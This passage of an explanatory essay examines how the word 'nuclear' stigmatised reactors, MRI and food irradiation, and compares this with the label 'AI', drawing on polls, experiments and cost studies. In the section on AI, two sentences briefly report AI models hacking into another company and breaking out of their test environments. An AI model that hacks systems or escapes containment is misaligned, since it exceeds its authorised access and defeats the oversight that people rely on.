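He adds a psychological explanation called displacement, in which people who cannot face one fear attach it to something else. Americans could do nothing about thousands of warheads, so they stopped thinking about them and worried about the power plant down the road. This is difficult to test. Displacement explains why fear of reactors rose as fear of bombs fell, but if both had risen together, a historian could have said that one had spread to the other. A simpler explanation for the timing is that there were few reactors to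 oppose in 1960, whereas by 1973 the United States had 37 operating plants and utilities were planning many more.

Weart's German example is also doubtful. He told Pethokoukis that the Green Party began as an anti-bomb party and later turned against reactors. But the party formed nationally in 1980, after several years of mass protests against reactors at places such as Wyhl and before the large marches against American missiles. At least some of the people who marched against missiles had learned to protest by demonstrating at reactor sites. Still, Nehring shows that environmental campaigners in the 1970s used the same apocalyptic vocabulary as the earlier anti-bomb movement.

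Gordin's more basic objection is that Weart treats the connection between reactors and bombs as symbolic when much of it is physical and institutional. Besides reactor plutonium and the Atomic Energy Commission's double role, Gordin mentions the uranium mines that supply both industries and the early naval reactors that powered missile submarines. People who connected reactors with bombs had noticed something true. The Christian Science Monitor's *Images that shape the nuclear debate*, a review of Weart's earlier book, criticizes him for describing the images his opponents use but saying little about their arguments. Weart portrays many of them as anxious people who are "allergic to authority". That may be accurate for some campaigners, but anxious people can still be right about safety defects.

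### Three accidents

Most Americans still supported nuclear power in the mid-1970s. Support was between 70% and 80% in surveys before 1977–1978, according to *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022), a report from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank. It then fell steeply as the accidents began.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and about half of one reactor's core melted. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test and burned for days. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi. The poll figures below come from CBS News surveys that Ramana collected. The surveys asked Americans whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

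| Accident | Approval before | Approval after | Official toll from radiation | Higher estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 69% (1977) | 46% (1979) | No detectable health effects | Some extra cancers downwind |
| Chernobyl | 46% (1979) | 34% (1986) | About 30 early deaths; perhaps 4,000 to 9,000 later ones in the worst-hit areas | 16,000 to over 90,000 eventual cancer deaths |
| Fukushima | 57% (2008) | 43% (March 2011) | No documented effects among residents; one worker's death accepted for compensation | 15 to 1,100 eventual cancer deaths |

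Approval of nuclear power fell furthest around Three Mile Island, the accident with the smallest health toll. The accident was probably not the only cause, because the earlier poll was two years old and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. The two polls on either side of Chernobyl were seven years apart, so the explosion may not account for the whole 12-point difference.

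The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the accident at Three Mile Island gave about two million people nearby an average extra dose of around one millirem, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Researchers at Columbia University found no convincing evidence that radiation from the accident had caused cancer. Steve Wing and colleagues re-analysed the Columbia data in 1997 and argued that lung cancer and leukaemia had risen where the plume passed. Their result requires doses far above the official estimate, and most specialists do not accept that doses were that high.

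The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed two workers almost at once, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. By 2015, some 20,000 people who were under 18 at the time of the accident had developed thyroid cancer, which doctors can usually cure. The United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates that radiation caused about a quarter of the cases among those in the contaminated areas.

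Estimates of eventual deaths differ mainly because of a long-standing disagreement about how harmful small doses are. Radiation agencies commonly assume a 5% chance of fatal cancer for each sievert, a very large dose. If an accident gave 500 million people an average of 0.0005 sieverts each, less than they get from natural sources in a year, this assumption would imply 12,500 deaths. No study could detect those deaths among the roughly 100 million people in that population who will die of cancer anyway. The World Health Organization counted only people in the more contaminated parts of the former Soviet Union and estimated up to 9,000 deaths. Its cancer agency included the rest of Europe and estimated 16,000. Greenpeace estimated about 93,000. UNSCEAR doesn't project deaths from low doses because it considers such projections too uncertain.

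At Fukushima the response did more measurable harm than the radiation. Local authorities attribute more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster. Many of the dead were old people whom officials had moved out of hospitals and care homes. Weart puts evacuation deaths at about 2,000 and says nobody would have died if everyone had stayed put. He is too confident, because people in the worst-hit towns would have received larger doses and officials did not know how much more radiation would escape. UNSCEAR thinks sensitive screening explains the hundreds of thyroid cancers that doctors have since found in local children, but some epidemiologists dispute this.

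### How far opinion recovered

American support for nuclear power returned to about 50% in the early 1990s. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that it fell below 40% again later that decade and reached 60% in 2010. After Fukushima, a *Washington Post*-ABC poll found 64% of Americans against building new reactors, but by 2019 both Gallup and Pew found Americans split 49% to 49%.

The drop in Japan was larger. In 2005, 82% of Japanese people wanted to build more plants or keep the existing ones. In polls after the accident, 41% to 54% wanted to scrap or reduce them, so at most 59% still held the earlier view. Ramana warns that polls by different organizations with different questions are not strictly comparable.

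Question wording also makes a considerable difference in the United States. Support is higher when the question mentions that nuclear plants generate electricity, and de Kirby and Nordhaus suggest that this may stop some people from thinking of weapons. The wording may also simply remind people of a benefit. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, asks about nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity" and found about three-quarters in favour in May 2026. That figure does not show that support has returned to its 1977 level.

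Many of these opinions are also weakly held. In one survey that de Kirby and Nordhaus describe, nearly 20% of people who said they opposed nuclear energy also wanted the country to rely on it more. They conclude that advocates overestimate public fear of nuclear power, because perceived benefits predict support better than perceived risks do, and support has risen and fallen with worries about energy shortages. But a weakly held opinion can still come from a bad association, and someone who has never thought about reactors may have little else to base an opinion on. In a *New York Times* poll after Three Mile Island, 36% of respondents thought the accident could produce a mushroom cloud.

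### Experiments on the name and the bomb

Historical polls cannot show what would have happened if reactors had not been called nuclear. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (2019), Ahmed Abdulla, Parth Vaishnav and two colleagues tried to find out by asking 1,226 Americans to design a mix of power sources that would cut carbon emissions. All participants received figures on the expected harm from each source, but only half saw the sources' names.

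People who saw the names gave nuclear power 6.6 percentage points less of the country's electricity than people who did not. The researchers calculate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would. If both figures describe the same comparison, people gave nuclear power about 16.5% of the mix when it was unnamed and about 10% when it was named. In earlier slides on the experiment, Abdulla (2018) equated the extra support for the unnamed source with more than 40 American plants beyond the 99 then running.

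Both groups saw the same risk figures, so different beliefs about those figures should not explain the gap, unless people who saw the word "nuclear" distrusted them. But the name also reminds people of waste, cost overruns and company cover-ups, and someone who objects to the waste has a reason that the risk figures may not capture. The experiment therefore measures the effect of everything people associate with the name, and cannot show how much of that effect comes from the bomb. It also cannot show how many reactors anyone would build, and Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) pointed out that the industry's biggest problem at the time was cost.

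Jonathon Baron and Stephen Herzog report two experiments in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2020). The first surveyed a nationally representative sample of 904 Americans and found that attitudes to nuclear weapons and nuclear energy are related. In the second, with 1,003 people, persuasive information about either technology changed opinions of the other. Baron and Herzog suggest that attitudes to weapons may drive attitudes to energy, though they describe the second experiment as exploratory.

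That second experiment matters more than the first because correlated opinions do not always change together. Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on other political attitudes and found that changing one often left related ones unchanged. Nuclear attitudes seem to be more tightly connected. Baron (2022), in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, ran another experiment in several stages and again found that messages about one technology can affect attitudes to the other. We can't tell from either result how long the change lasts, and reading a message in a survey is very different from living through twenty years of bomb drills.

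### Fear, distrust or proliferation

Three explanations could account for the connection Baron and Herzog found. Fear may spread from weapons to reactors, people may distrust the institutions behind both, or they may reasonably worry that reactors help countries make bombs.

Distrust of the government can by itself produce a correlation between opposition to nuclear weapons and opposition to reactors. Suppose half the population distrusts the government, and 60% of them oppose nuclear weapons and 60% oppose reactors, with neither opinion affecting the other. Among everyone else, both figures are 20%. Overall, 50% of people who oppose weapons will then oppose reactors, compared with 33% of those who do not. A pollster could easily mistake this for fear spreading from weapons to reactors.

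Weart himself says in Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, that a lack of trust in authorities is at the root of much of the anxiety, and that the authorities can only overcome it by becoming more trustworthy. But he also thinks that fear of the bomb helped to create the distrust. He cites polls, described in Schneier (2012), *Nuclear Fears*, in which the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in science fell from more than half in 1966 to about a third in 1973. In one detailed poll, unspoken fear of atomic war was a main reason. Vietnam and pollution were also in the news in those years, so it would be rash to blame the bomb for most of the fall.

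The experiments suggest that a fixed, general distrust doesn't explain everything, because if it did, reading a paragraph about weapons wouldn't change anyone's opinion of reactors. But reading about weapons could still make people trust the government less, and so like its reactors less. Researchers could check this by measuring trust after people read the paragraph.

Worry about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, would also make the two opinions move together, but it is not stigma. It probably explains only a small part of public opposition, since Ramana lists the concerns of most opponents as accidents, waste and low trust in the industry, not proliferation. A survey could test for this worry by asking about two identical reactors, one in Ohio and one for export to a country without nuclear weapons. Someone worried about proliferation should object much more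 to the export, because the United States already has the bomb. Someone who simply associates reactors with nuclear bombs should dislike the Ohio reactor at least as much, since it is closer to home.

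## Whether a shared word carries stigma

Reactors and bombs share materials, factories and a history as well as the word "nuclear", so opinions about reactors cannot show the effect of the word alone. Even the energy experiment that hid the names of power sources measured the effect of everything people associate with "nuclear", including waste and cost. Medical scanners, irradiated food and simple software are better tests because each shares little more than a name with the thing people fear.

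### Magnetic resonance imaging

The "nuclear" in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) refers to the nucleus of an atom. *From Numbers to Pictures* (Joyce, 2006) credits the physicist Isidor Rabi with coining the phrase in the 1930s to describe how nuclei in a magnetic field absorb and release energy at particular frequencies. It compares this to a tuning fork, which starts to hum when another fork of the same pitch sounds nearby. In a scanner, pulses of radio waves disturb the hydrogen nuclei in the body without making them split or decay, and the nuclei give off a faint signal as they settle. They settle at different rates in different tissues, and a computer turns the differences into a picture.

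The chemist Paul Lauterbur, who published the first such image in 1973, wanted to call the method "zeugmatography", from a Greek word for joining. Most of his colleagues preferred NMR. In the early 1980s, as the machines entered hospitals, American doctors and administrators began to promote "magnetic resonance imaging", or MRI. Steinberg and Cohen (1984), in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Imaging Technology*, a study for the US Congress, kept the old name but noted that the new one was increasingly replacing it. By July 1985 a journal article, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (1985), described MRI as the prevailing name. (*MRIs and the Perception of Risk* puts the change in the late 1970s, which is too early.)

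The usual explanation is that the old name frightened patients. Joyce says prospective patients and people living near hospitals distrusted the machines in the years after Three Mile Island, when campaigners were also trying to stop the arms race. John Mallard, whose Aberdeen team built an early scanner, told her, "Nuclear was associated with bombs and wars and God knows what." Fonar, the company of another pioneer, Raymond Damadian, says that doctors wanted to avoid any suggestion of radioactivity and that radiologists wanted the word "imaging" added.

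The evidence that patients were frightened is thin. Mallard worked in Scotland and was recalling American events almost 20 years later, and Joyce gives no count of patients who refused a scan. Scanners also spread quickly while the old name was still common. Steinberg and Cohen counted 14 in the United States outside manufacturers' own buildings in January 1983 and 93 in August 1984. In their introduction they list cost, difficult installation, doctors' time and uncertain medical value as drawbacks, but not patients' fear. Patients may still have been frightened, because hospitals buy scanners before most patients have any say, and some hospitals may already have been using the new name.

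Rivalry between hospital departments is another possible reason "nuclear" was dropped from the name. Nuclear medicine doctors give patients small amounts of radioactive material and trace where it goes in the body. They were used to physics and numbers, and Lauterbur remembered hearing that some of them thought radiologists could not be trusted with NMR. A machine with "nuclear" in its name might seem to belong in their department, while an "imaging" machine sounded like a radiologist's. Nuclear medicine doctors also had reason to worry about losing work, because X-ray CT scanners had already replaced their brain scans in many hospitals.

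*The Relationship of Nuclear Magnetic Resonance to Nuclear Medicine* (MacIntyre, 1985) reports a preliminary survey of nuclear medicine training programmes. About 45% of those that replied were at institutions with an NMR scanner. Nuclear medicine staff often helped with the work, but their departments controlled very few of the machines. MacIntyre, who spoke for nuclear medicine, was still writing "NMR" in August 1985.

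Radiologists would probably have won under either name. They already read the hospital's X-rays and CT scans, and their professional organizations had campaigned for years to control the interpretation of images. Neither Joyce nor MacIntyre reports that radiologists dropped "nuclear" to shut out their rivals. A radiologist could also have wanted to reassure patients while being pleased that the new name suited his department.

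Nuclear medicine suggests what might have happened to MRI under its old name. The field kept the word "nuclear" and, unlike MRI, exposes patients to radiation. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, one doctor in the field complained that more and more patients were refusing tests and saying they would rather have heart disease than cancer. Fear may have driven some patients away, but it did not come close to destroying the field. Americans had roughly 18 million nuclear medicine procedures in 2006. The field still looked for an alternative to the word. Diagnostic Imaging's *Promoters of nuclear industry seek support at SNM for new building* (2003) observed that the newer term "molecular imaging" gave the field "some wiggle room", and in 2012 the Society of Nuclear Medicine added that term to its name.

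### Irradiated food

Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams, often through the packaging, to damage the DNA of bacteria and insects so that they die or cannot reproduce. A dose of one kilogray means each kilogram of food absorbs a kilojoule of energy. In ground beef, about 0.3 kilograys kills 90% of *E. coli* O157, a strain that can cause kidney failure. Five times that dose leaves about one bacterium in 100,000 alive and warms the meat by less than half a degree Celsius.

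Gamma rays from cobalt-60, the usual source, have too little energy to make the nuclei in food unstable, so irradiated food does not become radioactive. Regulators limit the energy of electron beams and X-rays so that they don't make food radioactive either. The cobalt itself is radioactive and comes from reactors, and workers have died after entering irradiation chambers while the source was exposed. Someone who objects to an irradiation plant next door may therefore be worried about a real hazard, but the meat in the shop does not pose that hazard. Similar plants sterilize syringes and bandages, which patients accept without much thought.

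American law has treated irradiation as a food additive since 1958, so regulators must approve each use. They first approved it for wheat and potatoes in the 1960s; then for pork, fruit and vegetables in the 1980s; poultry and red meat in the 1990s; and spinach and iceberg lettuce in 2008. Since 1986, shops have had to label irradiated food with the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation" and the radura symbol, a green plant inside a broken circle. Restaurants don't have to tell their customers, and a sausage maker who uses irradiated pepper doesn't have to mention it on the packet.

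The exemption may help to explain which foods companies irradiate. In 2005 they treated about 80,000 tonnes of spices in the United States but only about 8,000 tonnes of meat, as one would expect if the label put shoppers off. But spices are also better suited to irradiation, because heat can spoil their flavour.

Supporters of food irradiation have tried softer names for it. In the 1980s some suggested "picowaved", and later they tried "cold pasteurization" and "electronic pasteurization". When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested the last two on focus groups in 2001, most participants thought the terms were misleading because they seemed to hide the irradiation. In 2007 the agency still proposed letting companies use "pasteurized" in some cases, but it never finished the rule.

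Shoppers have often bought food with the plain label. In 1987, when two California shops offered irradiated and ordinary Hawaiian papayas at the same price, the irradiated ones outsold the others by more than ten to one. A grocer near Chicago had a similar success with strawberries in 1992. Growers could pick the irradiated papayas riper, and the strawberries kept longer, so customers could see what they were getting for the radiation. (These were short trials with a lot of publicity, and curiosity may have sold some of the fruit.)

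The benefit of irradiating meat is less obvious, because a shopper cannot see that a chicken is free of salmonella. In trials in Kansas in the mid-1990s, irradiated chicken took just under half of sales at one shop when it cost the same as ordinary chicken. That is roughly the share it would get if customers picked at random, though some probably avoided it and others sought it out. When it cost 10% more, its share fell below a fifth, so a small price difference mattered more to these customers than the word on the label.

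What people read about the process also affects how much they will pay for the product. The economists John Fox, Dermot Hayes and Jason Shogren ran auctions, published in 2002, in which people bid real money for pork irradiated to kill a parasite. A favourable description of irradiation raised the bids and an unfavourable one lowered them. People who read both also lowered their bids, even though they knew that the unfavourable description came from an advocacy group. Reassuring information may therefore stop working once opponents circulate their own.

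Robert Tauxe, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimated in 2001 that irradiating half of the country's poultry, ground beef, pork and processed meat would prevent nearly 900,000 infections and about 350 deaths a year. He assumed that these foods cause half of the foodborne infections from five important germs, so treating half of the food would prevent a quarter of the cases. The result depends heavily on how many people fall ill. The CDC published lower estimates of illness in 2011, and with those the same method gives about 500,000 infections and 260 deaths prevented a year.

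The word can explain only part of that loss. Irradiation adds a few cents to the price of a pound of meat, and more if a company has to truck the meat to a distant plant. In a large 1998–1999 survey, about half of American adults said they would buy irradiated ground beef or chicken, but only about a quarter would pay extra for it. Meat companies also found other ways to kill germs, such as washing carcasses with steam or acid, so they had less to gain from irradiation.

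Shops had their own reasons to be cautious. Activists threatened food companies with boycotts, and a supermarket that sells thousands of products has little reason to risk a picket line over one of them. Some of this caution is indirect stigma, since a manager may refuse to stock irradiated beef only because he expects customers to fear it. If he is wrong, he may never find out. American hospitals may have similarly overestimated fear of the word "nuclear", although changing a name harmed them much less than keeping a product off the shelves harms the public.

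### Systems called AI

Many experiments on the label "AI" compare a machine with a person. In 2025 the business researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people generally trusted someone less if that person admitted using AI for their work. But a student may trust a professor less for letting a machine mark essays, whatever the machine is called. To test whether the word itself carries stigma, researchers have to describe the same machine in different words.

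Mesut Cicek and two colleagues came closer in 2024 by showing American adults descriptions of products and services that either included or omitted the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term were less willing to buy, especially when the purchase seemed risky. But they were reporting intentions about imaginary purchases, and the term may also have given them useful information. For example, a buyer could reasonably suspect that a television with AI records more of what its owner watches.

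In the most direct test, a pair of studies published in 2022 with about 1,000 participants in total, Markus Langer and colleagues described decision-making systems as "artificial intelligence", "an algorithm", "a computer program" and so on. The term used changed how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Stigma would mean that people turned down a system under one name that they would have used under another, not just that they rated it lower, and nobody in these studies had to give anything up.

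People may also rate AI lower because they misunderstand what the label means. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi asked nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain to judge news headlines. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate, even when it was true or a person had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Participants assumed that AI had written the AI-labelled headlines without human supervision, and a more precise label could correct that.

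These experiments took place before OpenAI's models hacked into another company in July 2026, so they may understate how strongly people react to the word now. But "AI" has also been a selling point, unlike "irradiated" on beef. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures found no evidence of AI in about 40% of the European start-ups that others had classified as AI companies. In 2024 American regulators fined two investment advisers for falsely claiming to use AI.

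### When a new name works

Dropping "nuclear" from MRI hid nothing a patient needed to know, because the word referred to hydrogen nuclei in the patient's own body. The new name also kept "magnetic", which points to the main physical danger. In 2001 a scanner in New York State pulled an oxygen cylinder across the room, killing a six-year-old boy. *MRIs and the Perception of Risk* argues that there is nothing intrinsically wrong with renaming a procedure to answer a public fear, especially one that experts do not share. It also notes that MRI use has flourished since the change, but use was already growing fast, so the new name may have contributed little.

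"Cold pasteurization" failed in the focus groups because it didn't mention radiation, which participants wanted to know about. Even if the process is as safe as ordinary pasteurization, a shopper who learns about the radiation later will wonder what else the company has left out. Schilke and Reimann similarly found that people lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed that person's use of AI than when the person admitted it. A company that renames its product to avoid public suspicion therefore takes a risk, since any journalist can reveal the old name. The risk is smaller if the new name describes the product more exactly.

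AI researchers have avoided the term "AI" before. When enthusiasm and funding collapsed in the late 1980s, many of them began to describe their work as machine learning or knowledge-based systems, partly to escape the field's reputation for broken promises. In 1998 the FDA approved an early program for finding possible tumours on mammograms, and doctors called this kind of software "computer-aided detection". A clinic could go back to that name, and it would tell patients more than "AI" does, provided the clinic still answered honestly when anyone asked how the software worked.

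General-purpose models are much harder to rename than single-purpose programs. A name that described one of their jobs would leave out the others, and hundreds of millions of people already know them as AI. The European Union's AI Act also defines AI by how a system works, so a company could not escape the law by changing the name. If a clinic's software runs on one of these models, calling it only "computer-aided detection" could hide important facts, such as the clinic's dependence on a company whose models have broken out of their test environments. The term "AI" is probably too broad to replace everywhere, but the makers of single-purpose programs can often avoid it.

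## Why reactor building stopped and what was lost

Dropping the word "nuclear" from the name of MRI cost hospitals almost nothing, and patients still benefited from the scanners. Stigma against reactors may have done far more harm, because utilities that did not build them often burned coal instead. But stigma is to blame for that harm only if fear is why the reactors were not built.

### Orders and cancellations

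American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 power reactors between 1953 and 1978 and later cancelled 124 of them, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | Arab oil embargo begins in October |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | Recession; electricity demand stalls |
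| 1975 | 4 | 13 | Fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | Three Mile Island accident in March |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | Interest rates reach about 20% |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. The slowdown in electricity demand that followed the oil embargo outweighed any advantage reactors gained from burning no oil, and utilities ran short of money. An official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* says utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of "worsening financial conditions" and lower forecasts of demand.

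The Three Mile Island accident could still have prevented a recovery. Montgomery and Quirk finished *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978) 14 months before it. They pointed out that reactor orders had always come in waves, and they declined to say whether this slump was permanent. American utilities ordered no more reactors in the next quarter of a century, but that does not show how many they would have ordered without the accident.

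Utilities continued building after 1979, finishing reactors they had ordered earlier. The number of reactors in service rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity grew from 11% to 19%.

### Why reactors became expensive

In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at fixed prices, well below what they cost to build, to create a market. After they stopped in 1966, utilities had to pay for cost overruns. Plants ordered in 1968 were initially estimated to cost an average of $155 per kilowatt of capacity, but those finished by the start of 1977 had cost about $460. Utilities kept ordering until 1973 partly because they did not yet know the final bills. The environmental movement also helped reactor sales at first, because new rules on air pollution had made coal plants look expensive.

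Between 1972 and 1976 the cost of newly finished reactors rose by 136%. Montgomery and Quirk calculated that rising construction prices and interest rates would have raised it by perhaps 60%. They attributed most of the excess before 1970 to bottlenecks, such as factories delivering pressure vessels late, and most of it after 1970 to changes that opponents had won in the licensing process. In 1971, for example, a federal court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that regulators had to consider all of a reactor's environmental effects. By October 1972 the trade magazine *Electrical World* estimated that the ruling had delayed 48 plants. The time from applying for a permit to running a plant grew from five years in 1967 to nine in 1976.

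This is the best evidence that opposition hurt the industry before Three Mile Island, but it is a judgment by two economists, who thought there were too few plants and too many differences between sites for a reliable statistical test.

In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated what it cost each of 99 American reactors to produce electricity, including construction, fuel and operation. They found that several cost forecasts for the next generation of reactors were far below the historical medians. In a later article on Three Mile Island, they add that utilities had begun building some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, which almost guarantees expensive changes.

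In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, which exclude interest during construction. In 2010 dollars, American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost under $1,000 per kilowatt. Those begun about five years later, but finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, cost around $2,000. Some of the plants still under construction that year cost more than $10,000. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that the accident had a distinctive effect on American costs and that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

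Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that interest is a large part of a reactor's cost. A utility that borrows at 10% and spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period would pay about $1.3 billion including interest if construction takes five years, and about $1.7 billion if it takes ten, although the overnight cost is the same. They also complained that the data were not public, and said that costs in the graphs rose from the 1970s in almost every country. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused trends in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final bills.

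The critics are right that utilities have to pay interest, but counting it does not obviously support the view that fear mattered little. If protests or new rules delay a half-built reactor, much of the added cost is interest, which overnight costs leave out.

### How much safety rules added

The most detailed attempt to break down the increase is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which first tested whether reactors get cheaper with practice. Engineers measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. For American reactors the rate was −115%, so each doubling multiplied the cost per kilowatt by 2.15. Costs rose within each of the four most common designs, so utilities' switch to more elaborate models cannot explain the whole increase.

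The researchers then compared 61 items in the budget of one standard reactor design in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineers' offices, supervisors and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost. According to a government database from the time, the causes included a rapid increase in safety rules, designs that changed during construction to meet them, and low morale among workers.

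To isolate the effect of the rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety checks that interfered with on-site work. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, some of it for safety. Most of the rest came from crews working more slowly for other reasons. In one survey, workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools, materials or other crews.

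The direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, and safety rules may have had a larger or smaller effect elsewhere, so the study does not show that they caused 30% of the rise in the cost of reactors. The study gives some support to people who blame Three Mile Island, because the amount of steel and concrete that crews installed per hour dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980.

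### When fear turns into cost

Even if we knew exactly how much safety rules cost, we would not know how much of that cost came from fear, because many rules had other origins. In the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables that controlled safety equipment. Stricter fire rules were a sensible response. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant were worried about its effects on Chesapeake Bay, including those of its warm water. Their lawsuit made reactors more expensive, but it did not depend on anyone associating reactors with bombs.

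Fear can also stop a reactor by raising its cost. Suppose a utility will build a reactor only if it costs less than $900 per kilowatt. The reactor would have cost $700, but rules and delays that stem from fear add $150 and rising wages add $100. At $950, the utility cancels it and tells shareholders that nuclear power is too expensive. This is true, but the utility would have built the reactor if either the fear or the wage increases had been absent. There is no correct way to assign each a percentage of the cancellation. A researcher who compared only reactors of equal cost would find that fear made no difference, because the comparison would exclude fear's effect on cost.

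The 1974 slump also made fear more expensive by delaying reactors, some of which then had to meet the rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By October 1974 utilities had postponed 36% of the reactors under construction, mostly by choice and by an average of two years. A plant that would have opened in 1978 might therefore still have been unfinished in 1979, and its owner would have had to alter it to meet the new rules.

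The reasons companies gave at the time do little to explain why reactor building stopped. In March 1973 a Georgia utility postponed two reactors because regulators had refused to let it raise its prices. In 1974 Georgia Power cancelled two reactors at its Vogtle site. Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* reports that the company cited opposition from citizens and changes in regulation. These were probably the same two reactors, in which case the company had both financial and political problems.

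Finished plants that never went into service, like Austria's Zwentendorf, are better evidence. The United States had one at Shoreham, on Long Island. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. The county decided that a safe evacuation of Long Island was impossible and refused to take part in a plan. The plant got its full-power licence in April 1989, after its owner had spent more than $5 billion, and shut for good two months later. Local fear of an accident was a large part of the reason it never went into service, though anger about electricity bills also contributed.

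### France and South Korea

France responded to the same oil shock by building dozens of reactors. The state-owned utility, EDF, ordered a few standard designs in large batches, and opponents had far fewer opportunities to intervene than in the United States. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones and shows that construction times and costs rose sharply in the United States.

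The French feared nuclear power too. Tens of thousands protested against a reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977, and one protester died in clashes with the police. In a survey in the 1990s, Slovic and his colleagues found that French people considered nuclear power at least as risky as Americans did, but had more trust in the experts and officials who ran it and were more convinced that their country needed it. Dread alone is therefore not enough to stop reactors. Opponents also need courts, hearings or elections where they can block them, and the industry is easier to stop when it is short of money.

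The cost of building France's reactors is disputed. Lovering and her colleagues used an official audit's figure of €73 billion. Koomey and colleagues say this omits €10 billion of engineering and other costs and €23 billion of interest, for a total of €106 billion. They regard France as evidence that reactors become more expensive even without an accident like Three Mile Island. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus replies that costs escalated dramatically only in the United States, where the escalation followed the accident and ended construction. His account of France is plausible if "dramatic" means an increase on the American scale, but his account of the United States is implausible because orders there had dried up before the accident.

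South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where overnight costs clearly fell in recent decades. It also built similar reactors one after another under a state-controlled utility. But the cost figures come from that utility, and no one has independently audited them. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and the government shut several reactors while workers replaced the parts, so some of the savings may have come from skipped checks.

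The governments of both countries kept building reactors through the 1980s, when Americans had stopped ordering them. But neither country left the decision to private utilities that could go bankrupt, so the comparison can't establish how many reactors the United States would have built with a calmer public.

### What replaced the reactors that closed

The harm is easier to measure when a working reactor shuts, since researchers can see which power stations make up the difference.

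In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut all five of its active reactors, including those at Browns Ferry, because of safety problems. Two restarted in 1988, but one of the others was still shut in 2003. In a 2017 study, the economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants in the region replaced the lost electricity almost unit for unit. Air pollution rose in the counties where coal plants increased their output most, and average birth weight there fell by about 134 grams, around 4% of a typical baby's weight. Low birth weight is linked with worse health and lower earnings later in life.

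Severnini connects the shutdowns to the stricter inspections that followed Three Mile Island. Closing TVA's reactors led to smaller babies, but that doesn't prove closing them was wrong, because the reactors did have problems. Regulators could have compared the harm to babies with the risk of running the reactors during repairs, but there is little sign that they did.

Japan got about 30% of its electricity from reactors before Fukushima. By May 2012 it had shut them all and was replacing their output with imported gas, oil and coal, which by 2014 had pushed up electricity prices, in some regions by more than a third. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21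 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600, roughly twice the number of deaths that local authorities attribute to the evacuation.

This estimate leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution, but some of the deaths it counts resulted from how Japan paid for the fuel. The government could have subsidized heating for old people while the reactors were off. Inspecting reactors in an earthquake zone after three meltdowns was not irrational, so the case for blaming stigma is stronger for the reactors that stayed shut for many years than for the first few months of the shutdown.

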